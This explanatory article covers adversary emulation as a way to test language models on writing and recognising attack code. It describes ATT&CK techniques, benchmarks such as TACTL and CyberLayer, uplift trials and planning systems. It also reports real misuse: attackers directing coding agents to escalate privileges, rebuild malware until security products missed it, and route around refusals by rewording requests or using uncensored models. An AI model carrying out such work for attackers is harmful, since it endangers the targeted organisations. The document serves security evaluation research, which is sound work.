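# Adversary emulation as a test of whether AI models can write or recognise malicious code

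## What adversary emulation is and how it came to be used on language models

In adversary emulation, a team tests an organisation's security by copying the documented behaviour of a particular real attacker, step by step, to see whether its defences notice or stop the attack. The method developed in corporate network security in the 2010s. Since 2023 researchers have also drawn on it to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because these models can write code that an intruder needs and can judge suspicious code. Both abilities matter to anyone who releases, buys or regulates a model, and they are hard to measure without an agreed account of what attackers do.

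### Copying a known attacker

Most of the vocabulary comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines adversary emulation as assessing the security of a technology by applying intelligence about specific adversaries and how they operate. Testers therefore base their actions on evidence from past intrusions. They aim to check detection and mitigation at every stage of an intrusion, including after the attacker is inside.

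Adversary emulation copies the conduct of one group or campaign, which sets it apart from three related practices. In a penetration test, the testers look for exploitable weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and list the holes to fix. The security company Rapid7 contrasts emulation with the work of testers whose only brief is to "break in however they can". Red teaming, as Strom and colleagues use the term, means thinking like an attacker without relying on known threat intelligence. The team tries to reach an objective undetected, which shows the impact of a successful breach. Breach and attack simulation is software that repeatedly runs common attack techniques to check that security controls still respond.

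People don't always distinguish adversary emulation from red teaming. MITRE's staff call the people who carry out an emulation the "red team", and in AI work "red teaming" usually means trying prompts until a model produces something harmful, without imitating a real attacker.

Companies took a median of 146 days to discover an intrusion in 2015, according to an industry figure cited by Strom, Battaglia and colleagues (2017) in *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics*. MITRE copied real attackers because their behaviour inside a network tends to follow consistent patterns, even though they change their internet addresses quickly and test their tools against antivirus products before using them. A defence that looks for behaviour should therefore last longer than one that looks for known files. However, the method covers only what somebody has observed and published, so a defence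 that detects a faithful copy of a group's last campaign may still miss its next one.

### ATT&CK, from tactic to procedure

ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour. Its three main levels are tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way an attacker carried out the technique.

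Phishing shows how the levels fit together. ATT&CK classes the goal of gaining a first foothold in a network as the tactic Initial Access, and Phishing (T1566) is one technique for achieving it. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) covers a narrower sub-technique, Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001), in which the malicious file arrives with an email. A procedure is a particular group's use of a technique. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, for example, the group known as Sandworm Team got its first foothold in many IT systems through Microsoft Office files attached to phishing emails.

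The difference between a technique and a procedure matters when a tester claims to have covered a technique. One technique can have many procedures, and nobody knows all of them in advance, so Strom and colleagues call full coverage of either techniques or procedures unrealistic. A single script tests only one procedure, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Strom and colleagues also warn that much of the behaviour catalogued in ATT&CK is ordinary. A command that displays a computer's network settings is included because intruders have used it to look around, but administrators run it all the time to fix connections. Strom and colleagues would log such commands without raising an alarm at each one. The same difficulty arises when a model has to classify code as malicious or harmless, since the answer may depend on who is running the code and why.

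The catalogue's first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In the October instalment of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part for corporate systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The main change in the April instalment was to split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so a count by tactic in an older study is not directly comparable with a current one.

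### Emulation plans and the software that runs them

An emulation plan is an ordered list of an attacker's actions, drawn from threat reports, that a test team or a tool carries out. ATT&CK does not provide that order. MITRE's first published plan imitated APT3. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a capable attacker who stays in a network for a long time.) MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* acknowledges gaps in the public reports available to the team. The reports focus on the malware, the first break-in and the attacker's communications, and few describe how attackers chain techniques together or what they do manually once inside the network.

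MITRE filled those gaps from general red-team experience. It also listed alternative ways to produce the behaviour of the group's own tools, so that operators could follow the group's habits while varying some details. An emulation plan is therefore based partly on evidence and partly on reconstruction, and so is any test that takes its tasks from one.

Nearly every plan uses a few other terms. The payload is the part of a malicious program that does what the attacker wants. Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which the attacker directs a compromised machine. The 2017 report by Strom, Battaglia and their co-workers describes a hypothetical intrusion that uses both. An emailed file hides a malicious program behind a harmless-looking document, the program fetches a second payload that gives a remote operator access, and the operator then works through a C2 channel whose addresses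 change every few days. For much of the rest of the intrusion, the operator uses administration tools already on the victim's computer, which antivirus software has little reason to flag. Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, is software on each computer that is meant to catch such activity. It records what programs do and can raise an alert or block them when the pattern looks malicious, even if each tool is legitimate by itself.

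Caldera is an open-source platform that carries out emulation plans automatically. Caldera's *Learning the terminology* defines an ability as one implementation of an ATT&CK technique: the commands, the systems on which they run, any payloads, and a module that parses the output. An adversary profile is a group of abilities that represents one threat actor. To start an exercise, the operator chooses a profile and a set of test machines, each with a small program called an agent installed. The agent checks in with the Caldera server, collects its instructions, runs them and returns the results. Caldera's parsers extract facts about the machine from those results for later abilities to use, so the exercise depends partly on what it finds.

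Caldera began at MITRE and includes a plugin for loading published emulation plans, according to MITRE's *Caldera* project page. It is now moving to the Apache Software Foundation, and entered the foundation's incubator for new projects on 19 December 2025, according to Apache's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. MITRE promises to stay involved in its development in *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026).

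### When the thing under test is a model

In an ordinary exercise, the attacker's steps are known and the defence is being tested. When a language model takes part, what is being tested depends on the model's job.

| What is under test | What the testers supply | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's defences | The documented steps of a real attacker | Whether people and software detect or stop each step |
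| A model as attacker, writing code | A description of a step | Whether the model agrees, and whether its code carries out the step |
| A model as analyst, judging code | Malicious and harmless samples whose nature the testers know | Whether the verdicts are right |
| A model as drafter of the emulation plan | A threat report and a test environment | Whether the planned steps run and match the report |

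When a language model writes the code, the test becomes one of the attacker's skill. Conventional exercises assume that the red team is competent, so they credit the defence when an attack fails. A model may fail because it declined the request, lacked the ability, or had poor instructions and no tools. A developer who wants the model to refuse will count a refusal as a success, while a capability researcher will count it as a missing result. If the test includes a machine with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, that software helps measure the model, so its settings affect the score.

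When a model is tested on recognising malicious code, the emulated attack supplies the malicious samples. The testers know which samples are malicious because they chose or built them. They also need harmless samples, because a model that labelled everything malicious would catch every attack but be useless to a security team.

Drafting is different because the target can still be an ordinary organisation, with the model as part of the test equipment. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, built a system in which a model turns threat reports into Caldera abilities and repairs those that fail. Errors in this process mislead whoever relies on the exercise, because a step that never ran does no damage even if the defences are weak.

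Another difference, common to all three jobs, is that a model may well have seen the material in training, because ATT&CK, the published plans and many of the accompanying scripts are public. An organisation's defenders can study them too, but a model that reproduces a public script from memory has shown less ability than one that works out the step itself.

Another MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, covers a separate subject, attacks on AI systems themselves. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has helped to strengthen it.

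### From MITRE's exercises to generated attack code

ATT&CK came out of emulation exercises. In 2010 MITRE set up FMX, a research environment inside its own corporate network, and began to hold "cyber games". One team imitated known intruders on a live segment of about 250 machines while another hunted for them in the recorded data. MITRE used a live network so that the data would include the noise of real office work. Strom and colleagues recall that the main measure of success was the question "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer it, both teams needed a common list of behaviours, which the first ATT&CK model provided in September 2013.

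The APT3 plan was a prototype, and MITRE said that it would not write one for every group. In September 2020, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense opened a larger collection, the *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020). It now holds 11 full plans, each following one attacker from first access to the end of the operation. The attackers include the espionage group APT29, the payment-card thieves FIN6, and Sandworm. Another 12 "micro" plans each cover one compound behaviour that many attackers share, such as finding, packing and stealing sensitive files.

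Researchers testing a code-writing model also need this kind of material, which pairs descriptions of attacker behaviour with code that performs it. The first tests of chatbots were informal. In 2023 one group asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for scripts matching the ten most prevalent ATT&CK techniques of 2022, and another collected examples of phishing text and malware that ChatGPT had produced. In *The Power of Words* (2024), Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues objected that such work relied on a few examples, with no reference answers to check them against.

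Their own study, from the University of Naples Federico II, was an early systematic attempt at this. It covered PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, which administrators and intruders both use heavily. The team assembled 1,127 PowerShell commands, each with an English description, from sources including Caldera's store of abilities, Atomic Red Team (a public library of small tests keyed to ATT&CK) and several security wikis. The largest group, 430 entries, fell under the old Defense Evasion tactic. The team trained three small code models to turn a description into a command. They used 80 per cent of the pairs for training, 10 per cent for tuning and the last 10 per cent, about 113 commands, for the test.

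Before this training the models were close to useless and tended to answer in Python. The researchers scored the output with BLEU-4, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share, and every untrained model scored below 0.3. After 30 passes through the training data the best model reached 21.7. Between 91 and 98 per cent of the generated commands parsed without error, compared with just over 97 per cent of the human-written reference commands. When the team ran the code, its effects on files, network and system settings were close to those of the reference commands. The trained models also beat ChatGPT 3.5 on every measure.

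The study's most useful finding is that code with a text score of about 22 mostly behaved as intended. In one published example, the model spelled out an option that the reference had abbreviated, which lowered the text score even though the command was equivalent. In another, the model added a stray word to a command's name, which made the command wrong although most of the text still matched. Similarity to a reference answer is therefore a poor guide to whether attack code works, and it can err in either direction. The text scores also probably favoured the trained models over ChatGPT, because those models had learned from about 900 examples in the style of the test set and ChatGPT had not.

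These results are dated and give little evidence of what a current model can do. One of the three models had only 220 million parameters, and ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old. The commands averaged about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they were single steps, not whole malicious programs. The study's method of checking text, syntax and behaviour separately remains more useful than its scores.

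Attackers have also begun to give such work to models. In October 2026, MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the campaigns in ATT&CK. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019, since updated) describes one procedure from the breach, in which the intruder told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to obtain higher privileges on a machine. To emulate that intruder faithfully, a team would need a model on the attacking side.

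## Deciding what the test should show and which attacker to imitate

Before a team writes tasks for a model, it has to decide what claim the result should support and which attacker to imitate. The wording of the claim comes first, because it determines what the testers measure and what they compare it with.

### Four claims about a model

A test with a model on the attacking side can support a claim about willingness, ability, uplift or autonomy. Willingness means the model agrees to do harmful work when asked. Ability means its code does what the attacker wants. Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. Autonomy means the model carries out a chain of steps and decides what to do next without human direction.

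| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Responses to a fixed set of harmful requests, scored by refusal rate (the share that the model declines) | Agreement taken as proof that the code works |
| Ability | Code that has the intended effect on a test machine, after a real effort to get the model's best work | A refusal, or a failure without tools, taken as proof of inability |
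| Uplift | Comparable people doing the same tasks with and without the model | The model's own score taken as a measure of the help it gives |
| Autonomy | A chain of linked steps in a realistic network, with a record of every human intervention | Success at separate steps taken as proof that the model could link them |

A model that complies with a request for attack instructions may still get them wrong. In 2024, Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 1.5 for instructions on ATT&CK techniques. According to Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries*, the models complied about 90 per cent of the time but gave accurate instructions in only about 45 per cent of cases. Judging the models by their refusal rate alone would have overstated how much they could help an attacker.

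The opposite error is to treat a refusal as inability. Safety training may hide a skill that an attacker could still use by rewording the request. For that reason, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) ran the phishing tests in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* on versions of Meta's Llama 3 without the usual safety tuning.

Knowing about attacks also differs from being able to carry one out. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports separate tests of the two, using sets of security questions for knowledge and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges for practical skill. In these hacking puzzles, the solver must recover a hidden string. The evaluators scored a single response per item, which makes the test easy to repeat but gives the model no chance to run its code, read the error and try again. With so little elicitation (effort to bring out a model's best performance), a score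 is better read as a minimum than as a limit on what the model can do.

Even if a model is proven able to write a malicious script, it may not help an attacker who could find the same script with a search engine, so a claim about uplift needs a comparison with people working without the model. None of the four claims is a measure of real-world risk, as *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues.

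### OCCULT's dimensions and its three benchmarks

MITRE's *OCCULT* framework (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) uses three dimensions to define what a test of this kind covers. The capability area is the part of an attack under test, such as the ATT&CK tactic Lateral Movement (getting from one machine in a network to another). The use case is the role an attacker gives the model. The model may be a knowledge assistant that answers a human operator's questions, a partner to tools such as Caldera (which OCCULT calls co-orchestration), or an autonomous agent. The third dimension is reasoning power, which Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* breaks down into planning, perceiving the environment, adjusting actions and generalising to new tasks.

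The MITRE team wanted to test more than recall, writing that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient" in a field as broad as cyber security (quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*). Its own three prototypes only partly met this aim. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) rated two of them low on reasoning power and the other medium, and classed none as a test of an autonomous agent.

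The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs, or TACTL, is a multiple-choice exam built around an attack scenario that a red-team specialist wrote. The software changes details such as usernames and network addresses each time, so a model can't rely on a memorised answer. The first scenario has 30 questions on 44 ATT&CK techniques. In early results from 2024, about 70 per cent of answers were correct. In the 2025 results reported by Cyber Security News, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered all 30 questions correctly, while Mixtral 8x22B scored 60 per cent. On a longer version, TACTL-183, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8 per cent and GPT-4o 85.2 per cent. The models did worst on questions about guessing passwords and stealing credentials, averaging under 50 per cent. MITRE files TACTL under the knowledge-assistant use case, but the exam involves no human operator, so a high score is evidence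 of a model's knowledge but not of uplift.

BloodHound Equivalency compares a model with BloodHound, a tool that maps the accounts, groups and permissions in a Windows network to find routes to the most powerful accounts. The testers generated a random network directory, ran 12 of BloodHound's standard queries on it, and gave the model the same data with a plain-English description of each query. They counted how many of BloodHound's results the model also found. Llama 3.1-405B identified 52.5 per cent of the high-value targets, and 35 per cent on one of the harder queries. Each query came with about 32,000 tokens of data, so the test largely measures careful reading. It also gives little indication of an attacker's prospects, since an attacker could simply run BloodHound.

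CyberLayer is a simulated network with more than 60 possible actions modelled on real tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, its designers meant it to be indistinguishable from a real terminal. In one scenario from the 2024 talk, a model had to get from one computer to another without guidance. The team ran each model 15 times and counted its actions. In 2025 results reported by Cyber Security News, Llama 3.1-70B reached its objective in 8 steps and left 32 artefacts, or traces that a defender might find. Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden that difference. A simulation can show only that a model picked a sensible action, not that the action would work on a real machine.

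Later models have overtaken all these scores. DeepSeek-R1 was already close to the maximum score on TACTL when MITRE published the results, so the benchmark can do little to distinguish stronger models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 publicly available agents could solve entire hacking challenges with little guidance, which goes well beyond moving between two simulated computers. Irregular, which based *CyScenarioBench* on whole scenarios because isolated tasks miss the uncertainty and dependencies of a real campaign, reports that existing cyber benchmarks are gradually becoming saturated. OCCULT's dimensions have stayed more useful than its benchmarks because they don't depend on how strong the models are.

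### Measuring uplift in people

Claims about uplift take more work to test because the testers have to recruit people. In an early attempt in 2024, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them offensive-security experts and half technical staff from other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with access to search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different system of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama 3 405B. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

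With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6 per cent fewer and saved less than two minutes a phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase in either hour.

This is weak evidence that the model didn't help. Results varied so much between people that only a large effect would have shown up. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved their results in the second hour. Meetings that cut into that hour may have made them worse. Wan and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

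In a separate test of autonomy, Llama 3 models attacked a Windows server by themselves in 85 runs. They found open ports and services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The test did not include more advanced prompting or agent designs, so this result too depends on limited elicitation.

A newer study for the UK's AI Security Institute dealt with the ordering problem by assigning people at random. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and gave the rest no AI access. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The estimates of uplift on the three complete attack chains were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On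 the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among more technical participants.

Refusals affected the result. The model declined at least one request from half of the participants with AI access, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Measured uplift therefore depends partly on how readily the model complies, and the same model might have helped more with its safeguards removed.

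Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours.

The models were newer and could run commands themselves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the better model from that of the agent software. One model also saved time by using progress another model had left on a target, but that saving is too small to explain the jump from almost no human successes to a full set. A team that had relied on the small uplift found in 2025 to rule out autonomous attacks would have been wrong within months.

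It is less clear who gains most. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that in a competition run by Hack The Box, AI agents made experienced teams more productive but were associated with weaker results among less skilled ones. RAND, the research institute behind the British trial, found hints of the reverse. The 120 teams that used AI in the competition were not randomly assigned to do so, and they may have differed in other ways from the 958 that did not. A claim about uplift should therefore name the user's skill level and the tools available, as well as the model.

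### What attackers have used models for

Testers can choose an attacker to imitate from incident reports, provided they look at what the AI model did as well as what the attack achieved. In known cases, models have done anything from writing single commands to carrying out most of an intrusion.

LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is at the small end of that range. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes its use against Ukraine by the Russian government-backed group APT28. The malware sent plain-language task descriptions to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The model replied with commands to collect system information and copy documents, and the malware ran them unchecked. Gianpaolo Russo, of MITRE's OCCULT team, told Infosecurity Magazine that human operators had scripted all of the malware's control. His team had already built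 a nearly identical prototype.

The malware PROMPTFLUX contained a module for requesting new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini, to get past antivirus software. Google considered it experimental. Its author had disabled the self-update function, and the malware showed no ability to compromise a victim's network. PROMPTFLUX is therefore evidence of what its author wanted a model to do, and a team that copied it would have to fill in a step that may never have worked.

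In the Windows malware CLOSEDQUORUM, AI models choose the next action, but existing code carries it out. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* explains that the malware sends a fixed menu of actions to DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini and follows the majority choice. A test of code writing would miss the models' contribution. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, worked this out by reading the code. Their copy contained placeholder keys, so they never saw it run against a live target. Talos also found that more attackers are using text meant to mislead AI-based scanners.

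A model also wrote almost all of VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux systems, before anyone could have used it in an attack. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) says one developer was probably responsible, and had an AI coding assistant draw up a plan for three development teams and then write the code. Within about a week, the framework was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The researchers gave the leaked specifications to a coding assistant, which began to produce similar code. This comes close to emulating the developer, but the specifications already contained much of the design work, so the exercise doesn't show that a novice could have produced VoidLink.

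Cisco Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, sorts the activity into writing malware, scaling up criminal operations, and looking for vulnerabilities. Safeguards rarely stopped these users, and one who met resistance switched to an uncensored model. Novices got crude tools that they struggled to improve, while skilled users got sophisticated ones.

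Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in which the model did more of the work:

- GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group, used agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to modify and rebuild it until they no longer did.
- GTG-50014, a set of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, gave Claude general goals and let it explore victims' systems and write and run scripts.
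- GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, ran agents around the clock to find vulnerabilities and write and test exploits.
- GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used agents to test web applications and exploit weaknesses without supervision.
- GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit and to build a platform for searching stolen personal data.

Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate because some of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step.

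These cases are a skewed sample. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and Talos could collect logs only from people who had left them behind. Check Point Research warns in *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) that more capable actors leave far fewer traces in open forums. A team that imitates a published case may therefore be copying a careless attacker, and if the emulation fails, a more careful attacker might still succeed.

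### From LAMEHUG to a written claim

LAMEHUG is a convenient example because its model, Qwen, only turned descriptions of tasks into commands. APT28 sent the emails, wrote the malware and scripted the order of events. If a developer wanted to know whether a new model could replace Qwen in that malware, the testers would begin by separating what the model did from what people did.

That points to a claim about ability. A claim about autonomy would not fit, even though the malware ran without a person at the keyboard, because a script made the decisions. Uplift would not fit either unless the testers also studied the people who build such malware. The conditions follow from the case. The model gets one request per task and no feedback, because the malware ran whatever came back. The written claim could then read:

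> For each collection task reported for LAMEHUG, the model gets one plain-language description and no feedback. It returns commands that complete the task on a standard Windows test machine in at least 90 of 100 attempts.

The testers should choose the threshold, here 90, before the first run. A high threshold suits this attacker because nobody was there to correct a bad command. Refusals count as failures, since a refusal would have left the malware with nothing useful to run, but the testers should record them separately. If the model declined 60 requests and completed the other 40 perfectly, the claim would fail because of refusals, and a change to the model's safeguards could reverse the result. The testers should also run hand-written commands for the same tasks to check that the machine and the scoring work.

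A pass would not show that the model could plan an APT28 campaign, or that security software would miss the malware. To test detection, the team would need a machine with EDR and a second version of the malware with fixed commands, so it could compare how often the software caught each version. If the team had chosen to imitate GTG-20006 instead, the claim would have to cover repeated detection and rebuilding, which a single request without feedback could not test.

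## Turning threat reports into test tasks

Once testers have a written claim and a chosen attacker, they still need tasks that a model can attempt and a machine can check. Most public evidence about attackers is prose. Security companies and incident responders write threat reports as narratives after an investigation, and *TRACE-CTI* (2026) points out that the evidence for a single technique may run over several sentences. Someone has to turn these narratives into ordered sets of commands. Choi and colleagues gave nearly all of this work to a language model, and their figures show how much of a report is lost in the conversion.

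### From a report to a Caldera plan

The test tasks were based on 11 reports on real intrusions that the Korea Internet & Security Agency published between 2020 and 2024. The reports average about 31,000 words and follow ATT&CK's structure, listing techniques under each tactic along with log extracts, file paths and commands.

The model first reads a report in chunks and builds an abstract attack flow, which lists the attacker's goals, each with an ATT&CK tactic and a short description of the method. The flow leaves out the original victim's addresses and passwords so that it can apply to another network.

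The model then receives the list and a human-written description of the test network, including its machines, their addresses and operating systems, the installed software and the user accounts. It produces a concrete flow that gives each step a command and a technique number and records which steps depend on which. For example, if the abstract goal were "collect documents from the compromised computer", the concrete step would contain the command to copy a specific folder on the lab machine. The system converts each step into a Caldera ability, arranges the abilities in order and runs them. Caldera returns the output, any error messages and the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program ended normally.

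Many commands fail at this point, so the system tries to repair them. It sorts the failures into four types by matching the error text against fixed patterns. The model then gets the failed command, the error, the network description, a definition of the failure type and a record of earlier attempts, and writes a corrected command. This can happen up to three times. The system does not try to repair failures that match no pattern.

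Choi and colleagues ran each report five times with each of four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they rated best overall, produced plans with an average of 27.3 actions. Of these, 69.63 per cent worked at the first attempt and 84.22 per cent after repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher success rate after repair, 87.86 per cent, but its plans averaged 13.3 actions. Repair raised success by between 14.59 and 17.23 percentage points, depending on the model.

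| Type of failure (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax: the machine could not parse the command | 245 | 101 |
| Dependency: missing permissions, or an earlier step had failed | 117 | 32 |
| Missing environment: no such file, path or network resource | 31 | 19 |
| Timeout | 26 | 4 |
| No repairable type | 57 | 0 |

Repair worked best when the model kept making the same mistake. On one report it added 33.77 points, largely by fixing a backslash that the model kept doubling in the same kind of command. On another report, the step that planted a web shell (a script for running commands through a web server) sometimes failed, which made every later step that relied on it fail too.

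The overall gain of 14.59 points over 55 runs is uncertain. It would need more than 200 repaired steps, but the table adds up to 156, and Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, so a current model would probably need fewer repairs.

### Precision, recall and F1

A plan can run perfectly and still imitate the wrong attack. To measure how faithful a plan is to its report, Choi and colleagues compare the techniques in the two. Precision is the share of the plan's techniques that also appear in the report. Recall is the share of the report's techniques that also appear in the plan. F1 combines them:

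F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a report covers eight techniques and a model writes a plan with five.

| Technique | In the report | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attachment | Yes | Yes |
| User opens a malicious file | Yes | No |
| PowerShell commands | Yes | Yes |
| Program set to start at login | Yes | No |
| Search for user accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Move to another machine through shared folders | Yes | No |
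| Compress the stolen data | Yes | No |
| Send data out over the C2 channel | Yes | Yes |
| Take screenshots | No | Yes |

Four of the plan's five techniques are in the report, so precision is 80 per cent. The report contains eight techniques, so recall is 50 per cent. F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 62 per cent, which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of 65 per cent. A plan therefore can't get a high score by listing only one correct technique or every technique in ATT&CK.

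Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 73.95 per cent precision, 52.48 per cent recall and an F1 of 60.50 per cent across 11 reports. (The F1 is the mean of the reports' individual scores, so it differs slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.) One plan that the team examined closely, from a report on spear phishing, kept the core of the attack but omitted most of the other techniques. Nineteen techniques matched, 2 appeared only in the plan and 35 appeared only in the report, giving 90 per cent precision and 35 per cent recall.

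Part of that loss comes from how techniques were counted. The model created and started a Windows service in one step, but these are two techniques in ATT&CK. The step had only one technique number, so the other technique was counted as missing. About one in twenty of the model's actions also had a technique number that did not exist in the version of ATT&CK the team used.

The three measures also ignore order, so a plan that sent out the files before breaking in would score the same as one with the steps in the right order. They ignore procedures too, so any phishing attachment matches any other. They cannot show whether a model told to play a named group would behave like that group, because that requires testing what the model does on a network.

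The list of techniques used as the answer key can be disputed. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, tested 29 automatic extraction methods on 90 reports about three well-known campaigns. Up to a third of the misclassifications were between techniques with similar descriptions. *CTI2TTP* (2026) treats extraction as a balance between recall (finding every technique) and precision (labelling each one correctly). If recall is low, the test omits parts of the attack, and if precision is low, it scores the model on steps the attacker never took.

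### AURORA and the value of reading the report

AURORA, an earlier system described in *From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), builds attacks from the actions of existing tools instead of asking a model to invent commands. A language model read the documentation of five public attack tools and recorded what each action requires and what it changes. For example, copying passwords from a computer's memory requires administrator rights and yields credentials. The resulting library has 5,555 actions. A symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, links them so that earlier steps provide what later ones need. The threat report acts as a preference, since the planner gets a higher reward for actions that match the report's techniques.

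To test how much that preference matters, Wang and colleagues generated two plans for each of 50 reports, one with the reward and one without it. The plans with the reward contained an average of 16.98 techniques from the report, and those without it 13.02. The increase of 30.5 per cent is statistically significant, but about three-quarters of the matches would have turned up without anyone reading the report. Real intrusions share many steps, so a long generic plan will contain a lot of them. A fidelity score therefore needs a generic plan as a baseline, and Choi and colleagues do not report one.

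They ran their system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ten of the reports from AURORA's evaluation and scored it against the attack chains that AURORA's developers released.

| Average over ten reports | Choi and colleagues | AURORA |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per plan | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| Execution success before repair | 32.90% | no repair stage |
| Final execution success | 65.17% | 60.72% |
| Precision | 27.31% | 28.25% |
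| Recall | 34.71% | 23.85% |
| F1 | 30.57% | 26.07% |

The newer system's lead is small. It had higher execution success on five reports, lower on four and the same on one. Its F1 advantage comes from recall, perhaps helped by its longer plans. The F1 figures here use the averaged precision and recall. Averaging the ten separate F1 scores instead, as the team did for the Korean reports, gives 28.4 per cent against 24.9.

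The two teams disagree about what AURORA does when a command fails. Choi and colleagues write that it goes on to the next step, while Wang and colleagues write that it removes the failed action and plans that stage of the attack again. Neither team describes AURORA rewriting the failed command. The released chains are scripts with a fixed order, so re-planning probably could not have helped in the comparison. *Bounty Hunter* (2025), a paper on a rival system, classes AURORA's execution as semi-automatic.

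The drop in the newer system's own scores matters more than its lead over AURORA. With the same model, F1 fell from 60.50 per cent on the Korean reports to about half that on AURORA's reports, and first-attempt success fell from 69.63 to 32.90 per cent. AURORA's reports are on average less than a fifth as long as the Korean ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that the model had fewer details to build commands from, which would explain the extra failures. A team that generates tasks from short public advisories should expect results closer to the lower figures.

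### When a command runs but achieves nothing

In these results, "execution success" means that Caldera ran the action and got back a result that counted as successful. This rule for deciding whether an attempt passed, called an oracle, is weak because a command that copies every document from an empty folder can finish without an error and collect nothing.

The instructions make the problem worse by letting the model write a placeholder that only prints text when a real command is impossible. Such a command will almost always run. One published repair handles a failed information-gathering command by producing fallback output. Choi and colleagues do not report how many placeholders their plans contained. The 84.22 per cent is therefore the share of steps that ran, and the share that carried out the attacker's action is probably lower.

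The same doubt applies to their finding that the plans from all 11 reports achieved the attacker's final goal. A plan passed if an action with the right tactic and technique ran successfully. For ten of the reports, the goal included sending data out through the C2 channel, and uploading an empty file could apparently have passed. The team had also switched off Windows Defender. The lab machines passed 91 per cent of the items on an official Korean security checklist, but the failed items included antivirus software, the firewall and the latest security patches.

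Wang and colleagues judged AURORA's attacks by their effects. Privilege escalation counted only if the attack obtained higher rights, and exfiltration only if the collected data reached the attacker. By that standard, they also found a fault in MITRE's hand-built emulation of the criminal group FIN7. The plan counted copying stored password data as privilege escalation, although an attacker would have to do more with that data before gaining any rights.

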